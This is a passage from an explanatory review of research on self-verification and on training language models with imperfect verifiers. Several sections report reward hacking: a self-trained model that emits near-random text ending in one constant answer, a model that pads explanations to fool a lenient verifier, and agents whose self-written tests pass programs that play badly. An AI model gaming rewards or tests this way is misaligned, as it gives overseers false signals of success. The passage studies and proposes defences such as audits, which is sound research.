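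Alternating worked better than practising both tasks in every training step, which gave the 7-billion-parameter model only 37.2%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, had nevertheless made a mixed design work. They adjusted the reward for checking to how often the model solved each problem. If G_c of its G attempts were correct and G_i were incorrect, the rewards were

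2G_i/G for accepting a correct answer and 2G_c/G for rejecting an incorrect one.

A wrong verdict received no reward. If six of eight attempts are correct, accepting a correct answer earns 0.5 and rejecting an incorrect one earns 1.5. A model that accepts everything averages 0.375, as does one that rejects everything, while a perfect verifier averages 0.75. Always accepting therefore earns no more than always rejecting, even when most answers are correct.

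Compared with training on solving alone, training on both solving and checking raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 52.9% to 56.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average rose only from 43.0% to 43.8%, and accuracy on one benchmark, AMC 2023, fell.

The model's checks still let many mistakes through. The Qwen model judged 87.2% of its own MATH500 solutions correctly, but 83.6% of its answers were right, so accepting every solution would have scored nearly as well. Its published accuracy and F1 score imply that it accepted about 99% of its correct solutions and nearly three quarters of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. When a vote over 16 attempts was weighted by these judgments, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.2% on MATH500 but fell from 21.7% to 19.0% on AIME 2025.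 The smaller model improved more, from 52.0% to 57.7% on AIME 2024.

Training a model to check as well as solve takes more computation. If a model writes k solutions to each of N problems and m separate checks of each solution, it produces N × k × (1 + m) texts instead of N × k. With two checks per solution, that is three times as many. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids this by having the model write each solution and its check in one go. In the work on Aletheia, however, the model caught more flaws when it checked a finished proof without the reasoning behind it.

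The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes another way to limit the added computation. Its 560-billion-parameter model practises checking its own work only when its progress at solving stalls, with extra weight on difficult cases. Meituan reports that this sped up training and improved the model's solutions, but doesn't quantify the improvement.

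## Training a model on verdicts that can be wrong

The studies in the previous section based every reward on an answer key. Without a key, developers have to reward a model for satisfying a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. A verifier that is good at choosing among answers can fail badly as a source of reward, because training, unlike choosing, changes the model's answers and favours whatever the verifier accepts most readily. When the reward rises while real performance falls, researchers call this *reward hacking*.

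### A rare error that takes over

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones. One answer in a thousand is wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts. Keeping only accepted answers raises accuracy to 75%. The errors that are always accepted hardly matter when the verifier is used to choose among answers, because a set of five attempts contains one in only about 1 of every 200 questions.

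Now train the model on its accepted answers, have it answer again, and repeat. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix it was trained on, each round multiplies the share of every kind of answer by its acceptance rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 1:

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Special wrong answers | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.1% | 48% |
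| 1 | 75% | 0.2% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 40 | 86% | 14% | 91% |
| 57 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 80 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

After five rounds, the training appears very successful. The reward, shown in the last column, never falls, so a developer who watches only the reward gets no warning of the problems that follow.

The special kind of wrong answer takes over because the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts correct answers. If the verifier accepted it 80% of the time, correct answers would eventually take over instead, even though 80% is a very high false positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an arithmetic experiment that fits this. When the verifier accepted any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the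 feature worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes as the verifier. At each training step, the model answers each problem 32 times. The most common answer replaces the answer key, and every attempt that reached it earns a reward of 1. In the theatre example, where three of the five attempts gave 1581, this method would reward those three wrong answers and penalise the right one.

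Rewarding a model for agreeing with its majority answer can work even when that answer is often wrong, at least early in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If all 32 attempts at a problem are wrong and the most common answer appears three times, the other 29 attempts still correctly receive zero. Majority rewards are therefore fairly accurate as long as the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers, but training it to agree with the majority makes them less spread out.

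Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. At its best, the self-trained model had roughly twice the accuracy of the original. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers. On the third and hardest, a set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance. Its accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

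The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The reward doesn't measure correctness, so the early gains lasted only while solving the problem was the easiest way to be consistent.

The researchers tried three remedies:

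- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to find the right moment.
- **Freezing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those votes throughout. This removed the instability and worked about as well as fresh votes did at their best.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO put off the collapse for at least three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Picking the problems where the majority was largest worked too, and that requires no answer key.

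Training on frozen labels worked, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the original model's votes and that the model gained little from judging itself again as it improved.

All of these results come from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose gains are hard to interpret. According to Gupta and Joshi, *random* rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, but did little for models from other families. One proposed explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. Almost any reward may therefore have produced some of the early gains seen with majority rewards. The evidence for the collapse is stronger, since several other groups have seen it. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

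A little outside information helps a lot. In the survey's examples, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully. Rewarding the majority answer only if it had a Lean proof worked about as well as training on the true answers.

### The sharpening theory

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory of sharpening to explain how training without outside feedback could help a model even though it creates no new information. According to the theory, a model may be capable of good responses that it rarely produces, and training can make them common.

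Huang and colleagues use the simplest measure of how highly the model rates a response, the probability π(y | x) that the original model gives to the whole response y to a question x. Let y\*(x) be the most probable response under π. A model is *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if it produces y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ for at least a share 1 − ε of questions.

A model writes one word at a time, so it may not give its most probable response. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it has two equally likely continuations, and after "B" it has one with probability 0.9. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a response with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and misses the one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For long responses, finding the most probable one can be intractable, but scoring a given response is easy, and the model can exploit this gap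 between solving and checking.

The method Huang and colleagues analyse samples N responses to each of n questions, keeps the most probable response to each question, and trains on those. How many samples it needs depends on the *coverage coefficient*

C = the average over x of 1/π(y\*(x) | x).

If the best response has probability 0.1 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is (10 + 1000)/2 = 505, and nearly all of it comes from the hard half. The main guarantee is that the method produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model, except with a small probability ρ, from a total number of samples of the order of

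C × log(M/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δ × ε²),

where M is the number of different models that training could produce. One of those models has to be able to imitate the selected responses. Halving ε, the share of questions on which the model may fail, quadruples the cost. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this, if the set of possible models has enough structure.

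The guarantee is about y\*(x), the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. If the most probable solution to the theatre question ends in 1581, a perfectly sharpened model will answer 1581 almost every time. Whether sharpening helps therefore has to be tested. Huang and colleagues took the most probable of 50 responses from each of seven models on six tasks, and this often did better than picking the most likely word at each step.

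The theory is also consistent with the results from frozen labels. In the theory, the original model makes all the judgments, so the training target is fixed. In Shafayat and colleagues' main method, the target changes as the model does, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Better use of old abilities

If self-training only sharpens, a trained model should beat the original when it has a few attempts, but lose its advantage when the original has many. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this with a verifier that makes no mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was given two examples of a change to a piece of text and had to write a small program that made the same change elsewhere. The verifier was a program that checked each attempt on further examples. The model then trained on its own successes, with no larger model involved.

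With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved more tasks than the original. On the easier of two test sets, the gain was 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. On the harder set, it was 3.2 and then 3.9, which is hard to distinguish from a steady gain. With 64 attempts, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs.

Song and colleagues had blamed a similar loss on their verifier's errors, but Strozzi found the loss even with a verifier that made none. Training on successes may mostly repeat the solutions the model finds often and crowd out those it finds rarely. However, the experiment was short, and Strozzi notes that models trained with much longer reinforcement learning have reportedly solved problems that the original models couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

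Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured what self-generated verdicts cost compared with true ones. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model judged each of its solutions several times, and training favoured solutions it had mostly accepted over ones it had mostly rejected. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters started at 31.0% accuracy:

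| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round of self-verification | 40.7% |
| Revising solutions after feedback | 42.2% |
| Three rounds of self-verification | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles first, then harder ones | 44.8% |
| One round with true verdicts | 46.6% |
| Best result with true verdicts | 53.3% |

One round of self-verification thus produced roughly 60% of the gain from one round with true verdicts. Further rounds added little, and the model remained poor at puzzles with six to eight people. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, presumably because it was too weak to verify its own answers reliably.

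The 12-billion-parameter model is the exception. With revision and feedback it reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when trained with true verdicts. This suggests that on these puzzles the larger model's judgments were about as useful for training as an answer key. The result is consistent with the sharpening account, because true verdicts also only select among solutions the model wrote itself.

### Training beside an exact verifier

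These studies measure performance after training or at intervals. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where every output can be scored exactly. The model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, mattered. A program works out the true reasons from all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values. An explanation scores well if it names the features that determined the decision and no others.

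The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact verifier, and again with versions that each had one deliberate flaw. The exact verifier scored everything in the background. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs:

| Verifier used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
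| Checks that the named features settle the decision, ignores extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
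| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit both verifiers that ignored extra features by naming more and more features, since a long enough list always contains the right ones. In the first of these runs, the flawed verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. When the verifier checked only the decision, the model always got it right, so every attempt earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

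The verifier with a missing rule did no harm, although it was wrong about many decisions. Its scores were inaccurate, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this type of training uses only the comparison. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier beforehand on pairs of explanations of known quality and counting how often it prefers the worse one. They also recommend checking whether it scores too high or too low on average, because lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones with the same rate of wrong preferences.

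The last figure, 0.22, seems unreliable as a measure of the effect's size, though the effect's direction seems solid. In ten repeat runs with different software and models, the verifier that ignored extra features always did worse than the exact one, but by 0.02 to 0.10, and the researchers couldn't find out why the gap was smaller.

### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when reward and correctness part ways. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, accuracy is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for how fast the two shares are changing, accuracy falls whenever

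p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′.

For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%, accuracy drops from 35% to 33%.

They then prove that monitoring the training record alone cannot detect this. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where all the accepted answers are right and one where some are wrong. The rewards are the same in both, so the model learns the same things and the logs are identical. Any alarm based on the logs would therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no correction based only on the logs is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

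An *audit*, in which someone checks whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct, can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Moya and colleagues showed this with a half-billion-parameter model that had to rewrite a string of digits, while the verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and steered training away from the errors they found, 95.2% were correct. They had made the failure easy to reach by putting a wrong answer with the right ending in every prompt, so the result of ordinary training shows that this failure is possible but not that it is typical.

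The case also shows a limit of the example with the special wrong answers. In that example, two kinds of answer that the verifier always accepts would stay in the same ratio forever. In a real model, training on one question changes its answers to others, so a simple wrong habit that the verifier accepts on every question can displace correct answers that are harder to produce.

### Agents that write their own tests

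Reward hacking can also happen without training, as it did in the refinement loops of the previous section. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten rounds to improve a program that plays Atari games. The models also wrote the tests that measured their progress.

The programs scored almost perfectly on these tests but played badly. GPT-5.5's Breakout programs got a perfect score on the model's own tests but averaged 7.4 points in the game, where random play gets 1.7 and a person about 30. Its Pong programs also passed every test and lost 21–0, the worst possible result. A model that misunderstands the game will write the same misunderstanding into its program and its tests, so this can happen without cheating. Forbidding the models to weaken their tests didn't close the gap between test scores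 and play.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. The system played the new program and the old one in games that the model couldn't see, rejected the new one if it was clearly worse, and told the model only "accept" or "reject". GPT-5.5's average Breakout score rose to 15.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 7.9 to 30.0. All six models tested did better with the audit than with no protection, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each had only three runs and scores varied widely between runs. When the choice to go back to the old program was based on GPT-5.5's own tests instead, it scored 7.2, so rollback alone doesn't explain that model's gain.

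### The errors that training tolerates

Some researchers have found that training copes well with a faulty verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. With some probability, they reversed the results for all of the model's attempts at a problem. At rates up to 20%, the model's final score stayed within 1 point of a clean run, and at 30% within about 2. (With so few runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.)

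Training compares the attempts at a problem with one another, so reversing all the results produces an equally strong push in the wrong direction. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength and still points the right way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes more generally that errors mainly slow learning down if the verifier's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the false positive rate is higher, wrong answers come to dominate.

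By that rule, the verifier in the example at the start of this section should have been safe, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. It failed because the 20% was an average over all wrong answers, and one kind of wrong answer always passed. A model can learn to produce that kind of answer. The theory covers errors that fall on wrong answers at random, which a model can't learn to exploit. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, and they say that their experiments don't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model's judgment, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests.

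Even lasting errors can be harmless if the model has no general way to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model twice, once with the roughly three tests per task that a popular benchmark supplies and once with about a hundred. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two trained models scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. About half of the programs that Zhang had flagged as wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. But the model already wrote such programs before training, and they didn't become more common over 400 training steps. The bugs mostly differed from task to task, so there was no single habit to reinforce.

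Random errors also harm training, some models more than others. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the reported tolerance of errors may partly be a property of Qwen.
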